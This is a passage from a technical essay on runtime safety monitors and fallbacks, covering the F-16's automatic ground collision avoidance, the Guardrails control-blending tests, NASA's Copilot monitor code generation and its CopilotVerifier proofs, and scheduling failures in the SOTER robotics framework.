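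To make "do not impede" measurable, the developers had pilots fly at terrain in varied conditions and pull up at their own comfort threshold. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. From these results the developers derived what they called a nuisance budget, the time between the moment when an automatic recovery would no longer annoy the pilot and the last moment when a maximum-performance recovery would still clear the ground. Flynn, a test pilot, told Aviation Today (2018) that extensive testing had produced a threshold of 1.5 seconds.

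Earlier work measured nuisance by height above the ground. Skoog argues for measuring it by time instead, because time accounts for differences in speed and dive angle. A margin of 150 metres is 1.5 seconds for a jet descending at 100 m/s, but 0.5 seconds at 300 m/s.

Pilots also wanted the recovery to be aggressive. A gentle pull-up has to begin early, when the pilot may still have a good plan, but a hard one can wait until almost no rational pilot would still be diving. Skoog recalls in Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight* that pilots readily accepted this argument. They told him that anyone with only a split second left obviously doesn't understand the situation and should not be in control.

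The trigger therefore has to fire within a window of about a second and a half. If it fires too early, pilots will consider it a nuisance, and if it fires too late, the jet will hit the ground. Errors in the system must not cause it to fire outside this window.

### How much height a recovery needs

The formula for the drone's stopping distance also gives the height that a recovery needs, at least in one dimension. Suppose a jet is descending at v = 100 m/s and the pull-up accelerates it upwards at a = 40 m/s². That is roughly what a 5-g pull gives with the wings level, since gravity cancels one of the five. The height lost before the descent stops is

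v²/2a = 100²/80 = 125 metres.

If τ = 0.2 seconds pass between the decision and the start of the pull, the jet falls another vτ = 20 metres, so the monitor has to act at least 145 metres above the ground.

Suppose it acts at exactly 145 metres and something in the calculation turns out to be wrong:

- **The aircraft model.** If the jet is heavier than the model assumes and manages only 30 m/s², the pull-up needs 167 metres instead of 125. The jet reaches the ground still descending at 50 m/s.
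- **The terrain data.** If the real hill is 15 metres higher than the stored one, the jet hits it at about 35 m/s.
- **The delay.** If the pull starts after 0.3 seconds instead of 0.2, perhaps because the computer was busy and ran the manoeuvre late, the recovery needs 10 more metres.
- **The fallback.** If the jet is upside down, it has to roll upright before it can pull up, and each second of rolling uses about 100 metres.

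All four belong to the trusted base, along with the navigation system, the flight-control computer and the comparison code. Even a flawless proof of the comparison code would not help with any of the four. The pilot is outside the trusted base, except for the ability to switch the system off.

Designers compensate for such errors by triggering earlier, but the nuisance budget limits how much earlier. At 100 m/s, an aircraft travels 150 metres in 1.5 seconds. The 0.2-second delay uses 20 metres of that distance, leaving 130 for everything else. The weaker pull-up in the list would use 42 metres.

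Faster descents leave much less margin, because the height needed for recovery grows with the square of the speed, while the budget grows only in proportion to it. At 300 m/s, the same weaker pull-up needs 375 extra metres, and the budget allows 390. The student's jet in 2016 fell at more than 270 m/s on average. These figures are crude, since a real recovery follows a curve and the lift in a steep dive does not point upwards, but they suggest why the developers took such care with the aircraft model. Skoog's first objective for the flight tests was to measure how much the navigation, the terrain data and the autopilot each contributed to the total error.

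### Development and flight testing

Hook and Skoog write in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* that research on the system began in the mid-1980s and ended in 2011, and that the Air Force fielded it on the F-16 in 2014 and 2015. The F-35 received it in 2019. They also trace the ASTM standard for runtime assurance to later work by the same team.

By 2009, researchers had spent 22 years developing collision avoidance on one experimental F-16. Skoog reports more than 2,500 automatic recoveries and over 40 evaluation pilots. He credits the system with saving the test aircraft in 1995.

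A second programme then prepared the technology for production. Engineers simulated every run before crews flew it. Crews began with at least four seconds of available reaction time, meaning the recovery could have started that much later and still worked. For runs that recreated particular accidents, they reduced this to three seconds, then two, and never went below 1.5. They stopped sooner if they became uncomfortable. Staff in the control room monitored altitude, speed, dive angle and bank, and could call an abort. The planned tests covered speeds from 200 knots to the maximum, in dives of up to 90 degrees, upright and inverted, with various loads under the wings.

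Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* reports a total of 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups "without a single failure". By the rule used earlier for the drone, 1,670 successes support a failure rate below about one in 560 with 95% confidence, if the tests resemble real emergencies. Much of the confidence in the system therefore has to come from the simulations, which the flights helped check.

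The 98% figure often cited for Auto GCAS comes from a design goal. Lyons and colleagues explain that the designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of historical accidents of this type. The figure is a claim about validation, that the condition and the manoeuvre suit nearly all the ways pilots have flown into the ground. A system could pass every test and still not cover the remaining 2%.

### The record in service

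Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* gives an earlier count of 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. The manufacturer gives the highest figure. In JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*, the head of Lockheed Martin Israel says the technology has saved at least 12 F-16s and 13 pilots.

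These are strong results for a monitor. In the 2016 case, at least, it is hard to imagine what else would have saved the student. But to calculate a success rate, the Air Force would have to compare the saves with the crashes of jets that hit the ground despite having a working system. The counts also don't include needless activations in service, so we can't tell how often the system has pulled up a jet whose pilot was in full control. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because of its record of avoiding false alarms. A more recent paper, *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025), argues that researchers have still not paid enough attention to avoiding false alarms.

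Most of the documented losses that Auto GCAS did not prevent involved aircraft without the system. Major Aaron George and the photographer Judson Brohmer died in 2001 when their F-16, which did not have it, flew into the ground. An officer at Edwards Air Force Base said that an automatic pull-up could have saved them.

Retrofitting has been slow because only a digital flight-control computer can fly the fallback. Dayton Daily News' *New tech tool developed at Wright-Patt saving lives* reported that about 400 of the Air Force's more than 1,000 F-16s had analogue computers that could not run the software.

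Taiwan's older F-16s have the same problem. In December 2025 a pilot passed out, and his jet fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000 before his wingman's radio calls woke him. On 6 January 2026 another F-16 crashed into the sea. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) reports that Taiwan's jets still lacked Auto GCAS, and that the defence minister hoped to begin installing it by the end of 2026 and finish a year later. A former F-16 instructor warned against blaming the January crash on the missing system, since Auto GCAS takes its data from the mission computer and cannot act if that computer has failed. The new flight-control software was still being tested in October 2026, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026).

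Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will begin fitting the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers.

Estimates of its value for money vary. Skoog gives a return of 23 to 1 on the fighter project, whereas an Air Force analysis described in Airman Magazine found that each dollar spent would preserve $65 worth of aircraft. Even the lower estimate easily justifies the spending, because fighters are very expensive and the software can be copied to each new jet.

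A less visible risk is that pilots will come to rely on the system. Two arrows on the pilot's display move toward each other as a recovery approaches. Test pilots liked the arrows because they showed when the system was about to intervene. Lyons and colleagues worry that pilots could also use them to judge how low they can safely go, and treat Auto GCAS as a combat tool. The designers assumed that pilots would fly exactly as they did without the system. If pilots start pulling out of dives later because the monitor is there, they will depend on it more often than planned.

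### Guardrails: sharing control with the pilot

Auto GCAS leaves the pilot alone until the last moment and then takes over completely. That suits a rare emergency better than a limit that a pilot wants to fly along for minutes, such as the edge of permitted airspace. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system called Guardrails that takes control gradually. They tested it in September 2024 with the US Air Force Test Pilot School on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified to test new flight software. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, a human pilot flew the jet and deliberately tried to break the limits.

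Guardrails also works by simulating a backup manoeuvre, but the manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn instead of a pull-up. This turns the jet away from a fence without changing its height. Let h(x) be a number that is positive while the aircraft's state x respects every limit, for example its distance above a minimum altitude. Let h_b(x) be a second number that is non-negative once the aircraft has completed its turn. The computer simulates the backup manoeuvre for T seconds and calculates

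h_I(x) = min{ lowest h during the simulated turn, h_b at the end of it }.

If h_I is zero or more, the jet can still turn around without breaking a limit, so its current state is in the safe set. Computing the whole set in advance would be impractical because the aircraft model has eight variables.

The blending parameter λ then determines how the pilot and the backup share control:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, with λ = e^(−β·max(0, h_I)).

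Far inside the safe set, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has control. At the boundary, λ is 1 and the backup has control, which the safety proof relies on. The constant β sets how quickly control passes from the pilot to the backup. With β = 0.1 per metre, λ would be 0.05 when the margin is 30 metres and 0.37 when it is 10. If at 10 metres the pilot rolled towards the fence at 40 degrees per second and the backup commanded 20 degrees per second the other way, the jet would roll towards the fence at about 18 degrees per second.

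Unlike the optimising filter described earlier, this method needs no derivatives of the safety function, which take a lot of computation for an aircraft. But λ depends on where the jet is, not on what the pilot commands, so near a limit the method weakens harmless commands as well as dangerous ones until the jet has moved away.

### What happened in the tests

In the altitude test, Guardrails enforced a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The pilot tried to fly past each in turn and crossed neither, and λ stayed below 1 throughout, so he always kept some control. In the geofence test, he flew straight at a virtual wall. Guardrails banked the jet until it flew parallel to the wall, then for about 25 seconds resisted his attempts to roll into it.

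Later tests combined the limits. In one, the pilot flew at the fence from a 75-degree bank, turned away, and came back with the nose down, reaching the fence and the floor together. He pulled hard to climb, and Guardrails allowed the climb but held the commanded force to 4 g. Limiting the force can make it harder to stay above the floor. In the one-dimensional example, 4 g instead of 5 gives an upward acceleration of about 30 m/s², and the recovery takes 167 metres instead of 125. Guardrails can allow for this in its simulation, but it then has to intervene earlier.

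Singletary and colleagues count all 14 scenarios as successes, although the measured g-force exceeded its limit several times, by only fractions of a g. The guardrails restricted the commanded force and relied on a simple model of how the aircraft follows commands, and the real aircraft overshot. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding a margin or using a better model.

Singletary and colleagues also report that the jet bobbed up and down while the pilot was pushing against the floor, because λ kept rising and falling. Giving the backup more authority would reduce this, but they preferred to leave it with the pilot. Guardrails also began to act rather far from the floor, which kept the pilot out of airspace that was safe to use. Auto GCAS resolves the same tension with its nuisance budget, but Singletary and colleagues have not yet resolved it with comparable measurements.

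The safety proof applies to a simplified aircraft, a point mass with no wind and no equation for airspeed. Singletary and colleagues cite work on robots in which guarantees from simple models carried over to complicated machines, and they expect the same here. That is plausible, but the g-force overshoots show that the real jet departed from the model enough to exceed a limit. Singletary also has a commercial interest in the approach, as head of 3Laws, a company that develops this kind of safety technology for sale.

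Fourteen successes are weak evidence of how often Guardrails would fail. If the scenarios were a random sample of future flights, the results would support a failure rate below about 19% with 95% confidence. They were not, because the team chose them and flew them all in one aircraft within two weeks. The pilot's attacks made the tests more demanding than ordinary flying, but they covered only what somebody thought to try. A human flew every test, although the VISTA can carry an AI pilot. The mathematics does not depend on who sends the commands, but a program might send faster or stranger ones than a test pilot would, and these flights did not test how the real aircraft would respond to them.

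The flights are better evidence that the method can run on a full-size jet and that a pilot can fly against a limit for a sustained period without the system interrupting him. In some tests the jet lost speed rapidly, which none of the enforced limits prevented, and Singletary and colleagues now propose additional limits on pitch and angle of attack.

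## NASA's Copilot and the checking of monitor code

The F-16's developers built confidence in their monitor through decades of flight testing. A manufacturer without that time needs other evidence, such as the formal specification and machine-checked proof that Littlewood and Rushby ask for. Copilot is a set of tools for producing both. According to Perez, Goodloe and Dedden's *Runtime Verification of Hard Realtime Systems with Copilot*, the company Galois and the National Institute of Aerospace started Copilot as a research project in 2008. NASA now maintains it as an engineering tool and has flown monitors made with it.

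With Copilot, an engineer writes the condition to be monitored as a short specification, and the tool translates it into C, a common language for embedded software. Engineers can also write the C by hand. Aviation standards don't forbid this, and Schirmer, Torens and colleagues note in *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems* that the standards prescribe what a monitor must achieve but give no guidance on how to implement it. They compare the two approaches on the requirement that, after a command to climb, the altitude must rise over three successive readings within one second. This takes six lines in RTLola, a specification language similar to Copilot. Their handwritten version takes 41 lines and needs a separate timer thread. It also appears to contain a mistake, because it overwrites its record of the climb at every reading. An aircraft that climbed for three readings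 and then levelled off before the one-second limit would set off a false alarm.

Specification languages have drawbacks too. Schirmer and colleagues note that no single language covers every kind of condition, that most of the tools are academic, and that engineers have to learn another language.

### A thermostat in Copilot

A Copilot specification describes streams, sequences with one value for each time step. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025) use a thermostat as an example in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*. A temperature probe supplies a whole number x between 0 and 255, which the specification converts to degrees Celsius as 150x/255 − 50. Another stream holds the average of the last five temperatures, beginning with five placeholder values of 19.5. The monitor calls a function named heaton if the average is below 18 and one named heatoff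 if it is above 21.

Suppose the probe first reports 150 and then 95, which are 38.2 and 5.9 degrees. The first reading raises the average to (4 × 19.5 + 38.2)/5 = 23.2, so the monitor calls heatoff. The second lowers it to 20.5, and the monitor calls neither function.

The generated C program keeps the five temperatures in a ring buffer, a fixed-size array with an index that marks the oldest entry. At each step, the program compares the average with the two limits, overwrites the oldest temperature with the newest, and moves the index forward by one, returning to the start after the fifth entry. The program therefore uses a fixed amount of memory and does the same small amount of work at each step. Copilot ensures this for all monitors by rejecting any specification that depends on future values or an unlimited history.

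Because the comparison comes before the update, each reading affects the decision one step late. This hardly matters for a thermostat, but in a geofence monitor that runs ten times a second, it would add 0.1 seconds to the delay τ, so a drone flying at 15 m/s would need another 1.5 metres to stop.

### From a requirement to a formula

In *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification* (2016), Alwyn Goodloe of NASA, one of Copilot's developers, set out what engineers would have to show before a monitor could safeguard a system that they cannot assure in any other way. His list begins before any code is written, with the condition that the monitor will check. This condition should come from requirements that experts in the field have validated, and it must be precise. "Do not hit a pedestrian" is too vague. "Maintain five meters distance from any object in the vehicle path" is precise,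 but a car that obeyed it could not pull into a parking space, and Goodloe asks whether it is what the expert wanted.

His main example starts from a requirement that is easier to state: two aircraft must stay at least D = 5 nautical miles apart horizontally. The monitor checks manoeuvres planned by autonomous software. Let s be the position of the monitor's own aircraft relative to the other one, and v its relative velocity after the planned manoeuvre. The manoeuvre is acceptable if

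s·v ≥ ε (√(s·s − D²) / D) det(s, v) and ε det(s, v) ≤ 0.

Here det(s, v) = s_x v_y − s_y v_x, and ε is 1 or −1 depending on which side the aircraft pass each other.

For example, suppose the aircraft is 13 miles west of the other, so that s = (−13, 0). The square root is 12, and dividing it by D gives 2.4. For passing to the north (ε = 1), the condition reduces to v_y ≥ v_x/2.4 and v_y ≥ 0. If the aircraft are closing at 480 knots, the manoeuvre must produce a northward relative speed of at least 200 knots. At exactly 200 knots, they pass 5 miles apart.

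The condition comes from Narkawicz and Muñoz's *State-Based Implicit Coordination and Applications* (2011). They used PVS, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to show that an aircraft flying at any velocity that meets their version of the condition will stay clear of another aircraft that keeps flying straight. They also proved that the two stay apart if both turn at once without negotiating, each assuming that the other will hold its course.

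In the second proof, let v be the original relative velocity, which leads to a conflict, and v′ the relative velocity after both aircraft have turned. Let a be the relative velocity if only the first aircraft had turned, and b if only the second had. Then a + b = v + v′. Both a and b meet the condition for the same ε, and sums of such velocities meet it too, so v + v′ is free of conflict. If v′ led to a conflict, v + v′ would too, because the sum of two relative velocities that lead to a conflict also leads to one. So v′ is free of conflict.

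The model treats each aircraft as a point moving in a straight line at constant speed, so it leaves out the time a real turn takes. Somebody still has to decide whether the 5-mile margin is large enough to allow for that time.

### Checking that the specification makes sense

An engineer can make mistakes when writing such a formula in Copilot. In *Assuring the Guardians*, Laurent, Goodloe and Pike (2015) expect monitors for complex systems to become "as prone to error as the system being monitored". They built a tool that proves properties of the specification before Copilot generates any code. The tool uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true.

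One of their examples is a voting algorithm that had flown on a small unmanned aircraft. The algorithm compares redundant inputs and picks a value. They proved that, with ten inputs, no other value could have a majority. But their tool treats machine integers as whole numbers of unlimited size, so it can prove that a counter that starts at 1 and increases by one at each step always stays positive, although a real 8-bit counter returns to zero after 255.

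Goodloe used a solver in the same way on the separation condition. He proved that the condition gives the same answer when s and v both change sign, which means that the two aircraft agree about a manoeuvre. Another theorem states that no velocity meets the condition for both values of ε. As printed, this fails when the aircraft are flying directly apart, because det(s, v) is then zero and both values work. The version the solver proved presumably had a further restriction. A third theorem, as printed, only repeats one of its premises. It was probably meant to state that sums of acceptable velocities are acceptable, which Narkawicz and Muñoz had proved.

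Goodloe's printed condition also omits their requirement that the aircraft are not already closer than D. If they are, the formula takes the square root of a negative number. In standard floating-point arithmetic the result is a special value called "not a number", and any "greater than or equal" comparison with it is false. A monitor that raises the alarm whenever the condition is false would therefore still work. An engineer might rewrite the code to raise the alarm when the left side is less than the right, which is mathematically equivalent. But a "less than" comparison with "not a number" is also false, so the monitor could fail to raise the alarm when the aircraft are three miles apart.

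Simple theorems catch some mistakes but miss many wrong conditions. A condition that is always false, and so rejects every manoeuvre, has all the properties that Goodloe lists. Setting D to 0.5 miles instead of 5 would not violate any of them either. The theorem of Narkawicz and Muñoz is much stronger because it relates the condition to the distance between the aircraft, but proving it required experts and an interactive prover. Goodloe acknowledges that some of their results involve continuous mathematics that fully automatic tools cannot handle.

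### Getting the data and tracing the code

A monitor can't check even a correct condition unless it can observe the data the condition refers to. The separation monitor needs its own aircraft's planned manoeuvre from the software, that aircraft's position from sensors, and the other aircraft's position and velocity from radio broadcasts, all in the same coordinate system. Goodloe writes that problems with observability have often delayed his projects and sometimes stopped them. Manufacturers may keep the relevant data inside closed hardware, in which case the engineers must add a sensor or weaken the condition. Copilot samples variables at intervals, which avoids altering the program being monitored but can miss brief changes.

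Sensors also fail, sometimes by sending different values to different computers. Goodloe's group therefore flew a system with redundant sensors and several monitors that exchanged readings and voted. The voting algorithm let the system tolerate one such fault, but it was subtle enough to need its own proof.

An auditor then has to trace the requirement to the code. In 2016, Copilot's translation split the separation formula into many small C functions with names such as ext_sqrt_9_arg0. Goodloe's group added a way for engineers to label parts of the specification. The labels reappeared in diagrams of the generated code, showing auditors which part of the formula each function computed.

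### The fallback may be as hard as the original function

After detecting a violation, the system has to respond. In the thermostat, Copilot generates only the names of the functions heaton and heatoff, and the engineer has to write their code. The user is responsible for deciding how to address a violation, according to *Ogma*, Space ROS's documentation of a NASA tool that generates monitoring applications from Copilot and other languages.

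Engineers must verify that the fallback is safe from every state in which it might have to start, which Goodloe calls one of the thorniest problems in the field. A factory robot can often just stop, but an aircraft can't. Goodloe warns that in many domains a safe fallback may be as difficult to build as the autonomous function itself.

In the separation example, if the monitor rejects a planned manoeuvre, the fallback has to find another one, which is the problem the autonomous software was meant to solve. Narkawicz and Muñoz analysed several established algorithms for this problem and showed that one of them, Modified Voltage Potential, can leave two aircraft in conflict if both follow it at the same time.

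The F-16's fallback does not have to choose among manoeuvres, because rolling upright and pulling up works in nearly all the relevant situations. If a fallback has to plan routes through traffic, the engineers must verify a planner as well as the monitor and the switch.

Goodloe adds that attackers could exploit the fallback by making the monitor report a false violation, which would cause the system to abandon its mission.

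### Three ways to trust generated code

Even if the condition is right, the C program might still differ from it, because the tool that generated the program may have bugs. Scott and colleagues describe three ways to rule this out.

The first is to verify the compiler, the program that translates the specification. Researchers prove once that it translates every possible input correctly, so nobody has to check the individual outputs. CompCert, a C compiler, and Vélus, a compiler for a stream language similar to Copilot, have such proofs. Such proofs give the strongest result, but Scott and colleagues note that these projects have tended to take several people several years.

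In proof-carrying code, the compiler annotates each program it outputs with statements of what each piece should compute, and an independent checker confirms them. Schirmer and colleagues describe a version of RTLola that does this for Rust programs. Goodloe's group tried something similar with Copilot in 2016, but engineers sometimes had to edit the annotations by hand before the checker accepted them.

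In translation validation, the compiler runs first, without any annotations. A separate tool then compares the compiled program with its specification and tries to prove that they behave identically. The proof covers only that one program, so engineers must run the tool again for every new monitor, and the proof may fail even when the code is correct. However, this method lets engineers keep a compiler they already use.

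### How CopilotVerifier compares the two programs

Copilot's developers chose translation validation because they already had a compiler and their budget was limited. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Experience Report)* (Scott, Dodds and colleagues, 2023) first described the resulting tool, CopilotVerifier. The tool proves that, for any sequence of inputs, the specification and the C program call the same functions with the same values at every step. It also proves either that the C program cannot crash or that it crashes only on inputs for which the specification is also undefined.

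The inputs can go on forever, so the tool cannot try them all. It uses an argument like mathematical induction, called a bisimulation. First it defines what it means for the two programs to be in matching states. If a stream needs its last k values, and the ring buffer's index is idx, then for every i from 0 to k − 1,

stream value at step n + i = buffer entry at (idx + i) mod k.

For the thermostat, the tool first checks that the states match at the start, when both contain five values of 19.5. It then assumes that they match at an arbitrary step, when the buffer holds five unknown temperatures, p, q, r, s and t, and an unknown reading u arrives from the probe. The tool advances both programs by one step. In the specification, the values are now q, r, s, t and the converted u. In the C program, the converted u has replaced p and the index has advanced by one. The solver has to confirm that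 reading the buffer from the new index gives the same five values in the same order.

If the states match at the start, and every step from matching states leads to matching states, then they match forever. The solver performs only the individual checks. The bisimulation argument combines those checks into a proof about all inputs, and it cannot be expressed in the logic that such solvers use.

The thermostat example needs 5 checks at the start and 44 for the step. Ten of the 44 compare stream values with buffer entries, and 30 confirm that the program never reads or writes outside the buffer. The other four confirm that both programs call heaton and heatoff under the same circumstances and with the same average. That makes 49 checks for a C program of about 20 lines, but the solver does them all automatically.

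Scott and colleagues finished the project in just under a year. CopilotVerifier has 1,854 lines of code, and they added another 871 to an existing Copilot library. The project took little effort partly because Galois already had Crucible, a tool that works out the effect of a C program for all possible inputs at once. A team that had to build such a tool first would need much longer.

### The bugs it found

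The developers ran CopilotVerifier on the examples in Copilot's test suite and found several bugs in Copilot. In one case, the generated C code accessed a buffer outside its bounds. In others, the code was wrong or did not compile. For instance, signum, which returns the sign of a number, should return 0 for 0, but the generated C returned 1. A monitor that used signum to tell whether a drone was climbing would have treated level flight as a climb.

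The developers have fixed all of these bugs. But Copilot was more than ten years old when they were found, and its developers had already caught earlier bugs by testing it with randomly generated programs. Scott and colleagues think that such tests could have caught some of the new bugs but would probably have missed some of the memory errors. This is good evidence that the proof is worth having, since anyone who relied on the tests alone would have trusted a compiler that still had these errors.

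Another reason to check the generated code comes from NASA's software classes, which are separate from the levels used in civil aviation. The agency develops Copilot as Class D research software, but the code that Copilot generates has supported missions in the more critical Class C. Checking each output helps to justify using a less rigorously developed tool for more critical work.

Scott and colleagues report two case studies from aviation. The first is a monitor that warns when an unmanned aircraft is too close to another, or soon will be, both horizontally and vertically. It keeps no history, so the proof required only one large check, which the solver completed in less than a second.

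In the second, NASA's Langley Research Center flew Copilot monitors on drones. The monitors warned the operator before potentially dangerous changes of flight mode, such as a switch to autopilot without a satellite signal. To justify flying them, the team supplied CopilotVerifier's proof together with randomised tests and measurements showing that the monitors' use of time and memory was bounded. The proof covers the monitor's results at each step, but not how long a step takes on a particular processor.

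### What the proof leaves out

Solvers have limited support for floating-point numbers, which computers use for quantities such as speeds and distances. By default, CopilotVerifier therefore does not model what operations such as division and square root do. It proves that the specification and the C program apply the same operations to the same numbers in the same order. For the separation condition, it could prove that both take the square root of the same negative number, but it would not flag this as a problem.

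This approach also rejects some correct programs. If the thermostat's specification leaves the division 150/255 for the monitor to perform, the C compiler calculates the result in advance and stores 0.588. The verifier then compares a division in the specification with a number in the compiled code, and the proof fails. The engineer has to rewrite the specification to make the two match. A more exact mode handles basic arithmetic, but it stops if the monitor uses a function such as sine.

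Adding 1 to the largest signed integer is undefined in C, so the strict version of the proof fails for any monitor that might do it. Engineers can declare that the input never reaches that value, and the verifier assumes this without checking it. The proof then holds only as long as the rest of the aircraft's software keeps the input below that value.

The trusted base is also larger than the monitor. It includes Crucible's model of how C programs behave and the library that translates Copilot specifications into logic, which the developers have checked only by careful engineering and manual comparison. It also includes the functions that respond to an alarm, because a bug in one of them, such as `heaton`, could overwrite the temperature buffer.

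CopilotVerifier checks an intermediate form that the compiler Clang produces with its optimisations switched off, so it doesn't cover the final translation to machine code. With optimisation on, Clang may restructure the program in ways that the verifier can't analyse. Engineers who want faster code can recompile it after the proof succeeds, but then they rely on Clang to optimise correctly. CompCert could close this gap. In 2016 it did not support many of the processors that Copilot's users needed. It now supports more, but Scott and colleagues still list a return to it as future work.

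### Faithful code can check the wrong condition

Mistakes in the condition count towards p_B, Littlewood and Rushby's probability that the monitor is faulty. A proof like CopilotVerifier's reduces only the part of p_B that comes from translation errors, so a team that is 95% sure its condition is correct cannot claim a p_B below 0.05.

The thermostat has mistakes of this kind. The specification averages five readings to guard against noise, but after five readings of 19.5 degrees, a single false reading above 27 is enough to turn the heating off. A broken probe that reports 0 at every step could be worse, because the specification converts 0 to −50 degrees and the monitor keeps calling heaton while the room gets hotter. A range check would not help, because −50 is a valid reading. CopilotVerifier would still complete all 49 checks, since the C program does what the specification requires.

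Goodloe, following Rushby, recommends that monitors also check the assumptions on which safety depends. For the thermostat, this could mean a second probe and an alarm if the two readings differ. The engineers would then have to decide how large a difference to tolerate, and CopilotVerifier could not detect a bad choice.

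## Sharing a computer with the mission

A monitor has to run on time, even if its code has been proven correct. On most vehicles, the monitor and the fallback share a processor with the mission software, so they can run late or delay other programs.

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) presented a programming framework that gives each untrusted component of a robot its own monitor and fallback. In simulations, a drone using the framework patrolled a city for 104 hours, over about 1,505 km. A fallback took over and avoided a potential failure 109 times. The drone also crashed 34 times. In each crash, the switch to the fallback had acted, but the operating system did not run the fallback in time to save the drone. If the two counts don't overlap, the fallbacks rescued the drone in about three emergencies out of four.

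### How SOTER switches

SOTER protected the drone with three modules. One checked the routes from a third-party planner that the team had seeded with bugs. Another monitored the low-level flight controller, which was fast but overshot turns and could fly the drone into buildings. The third landed the drone before its battery ran out.

In each module, the monitor, the watched function and the fallback all run at fixed intervals. The watched function and the fallback both keep computing commands, and the monitor selects which commands take effect. The monitor checks the flight controller at intervals of Δ. Each time, it computes every position the drone could reach within 2Δ, whatever commands the controller sends. If any of these positions is inside a building, the fallback takes over.

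The monitor looks two intervals ahead because the fallback needs time to start. In the paper's sample code, the interval between checks, Δ, is 150 milliseconds, and the fallback runs at least every 60 milliseconds. If a check finds the drone safe for the next 300 milliseconds, the drone will still be safe for 150 milliseconds after the next check. If that next check fails, the fallback runs within 60 milliseconds, before the drone can hit anything. The drone then stays safe because the engineers designed the fallback to avoid obstacles from any safe state.

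The untrusted controller gets control back once the drone is so far from buildings that no command could cause a collision within 2Δ. Desai and colleagues present this return path as an improvement on most earlier designs, which handled only the switch to the fallback. With this return path, the untrusted controller was in control for more than 96% of the simulated time. In a separate test, a flight between four points took 10 seconds with the untrusted controller alone, 24 with the fallback alone, and 14 with SOTER.

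### Why the proof did not cover the crashes

The safety theorem assumes that every program runs exactly on schedule. In the experiments, the programs were started by the timers of an ordinary operating system, which puts a program in a queue when its timer expires and may run other work first, with no firm limit on the wait. If the fallback waits longer than the look-ahead allows, the theorem no longer applies. At its average speed of about 4 m/s, the drone flies 0.6 metres closer to the wall during every further 150 milliseconds of delay.

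Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which runs programs by priority and limits how long each one waits, would also have avoided these crashes, but they left testing this for future work. This is plausible, but such a system can only enforce a schedule, and someone still has to show that all the programs fit into it.

The rate of one crash every three hours doesn't transfer to real drones either. The simulation ran real autopilot firmware against simulated physics, and simulating the physics also took computing time. The crashes are a reason to worry about the mechanism, but their rate is weak evidence of how often a flight computer would fail this way.

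In a follow-up, *SOTER on ROS* (2020), Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues moved the framework to the Robot Operating System, a popular set of robot software that usually runs on top of an ordinary operating system. They call the monitor's check "near instantaneous" but give no measurement. A fast check would not have prevented the 2018 crashes, because the delay came after the check.

### A schedule that no longer fits

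To show that the programs fit, engineers first need the worst-case execution time of each one, the longest it can take on that processor with any input. Then they calculate how long each task might have to wait for the others. Caulfield, Kamran and Asokan (2025), in *Resolving Availability and Run-time Integrity Conflicts in Real-Time Embedded Systems*, use the classical formula for a processor that always runs the waiting task with the highest priority:

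R = C + B + Σ ⌈R/T_j⌉ C_j.

R is the longest time between a task becoming ready and finishing, and C is its worst-case execution time. B is the time the task may lose waiting for a lower-priority task to release a shared resource, such as a lock on the position data. The sum covers the higher-priority tasks, each of which becomes ready every T_j and takes C_j. The brackets mean rounding up. R is on both sides of the equation, so engineers start with a low guess and repeat the calculation until the answer stops changing.

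Suppose the delivery drone from the earlier examples runs these tasks on one processor, and B is zero:

| Task | Priority | Becomes ready every | Takes at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilising | highest | 10 ms | 3 ms |
| Geofence monitor | middle | 100 ms | 6 ms |
| Planner's steering | lowest | 20 ms | 9 ms |

The planner must finish within 20 milliseconds, when its next run is due. Without the monitor, its own 9 milliseconds of work and two runs of the stabilising task take 15 milliseconds in total. The monitor raises the total to 21. By then the stabilising task is ready to run a third time, so the planner finishes after 24 milliseconds and misses its deadline. This can happen ten times a second, although the processor is busy only 81% of the time.

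Testing might not reveal the problem. If the monitor usually takes 4 milliseconds, the planner finishes after 19 milliseconds and the system meets every deadline. The failure appears only when the monitor takes more than 5 milliseconds, perhaps because the drone is near a complicated boundary and the program has more edges to compare. The drone would then steer late while close to the fence.

Giving the monitor the lowest priority returns the planner's worst case to 15 milliseconds, but it puts the planner back in the trusted base, because a planner that takes longer than expected can then keep the monitor from running at all. The monitor's worst case also rises from 9 to 36 milliseconds. At 15 m/s, the extra 27 milliseconds add only 0.4 metres to the 30 metres the drone already needs to stop.

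The fallback also needs processor time. It has to keep computing commands throughout the flight, as SOTER's fallbacks did, even if it is in control less than 4% of the time.

Programs also compete for memory, and a monitor must keep old readings to check a condition that spans several seconds. *Dynamically Reprogrammable Runtime Monitors for Bounded-time MTL* (Hebballi, Poptani and colleagues, 2026) describes a common software method that keeps a table with one row for every time step the condition spans and one column for every operator in it. A 10-second condition checked 85 times a second needs about 850 rows, and each new reading can require processing the whole table. A monitor that keeps a vehicle's entire history uses more and more memory until the vehicle stops or the memory runs out.

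### Watching a program without slowing it down

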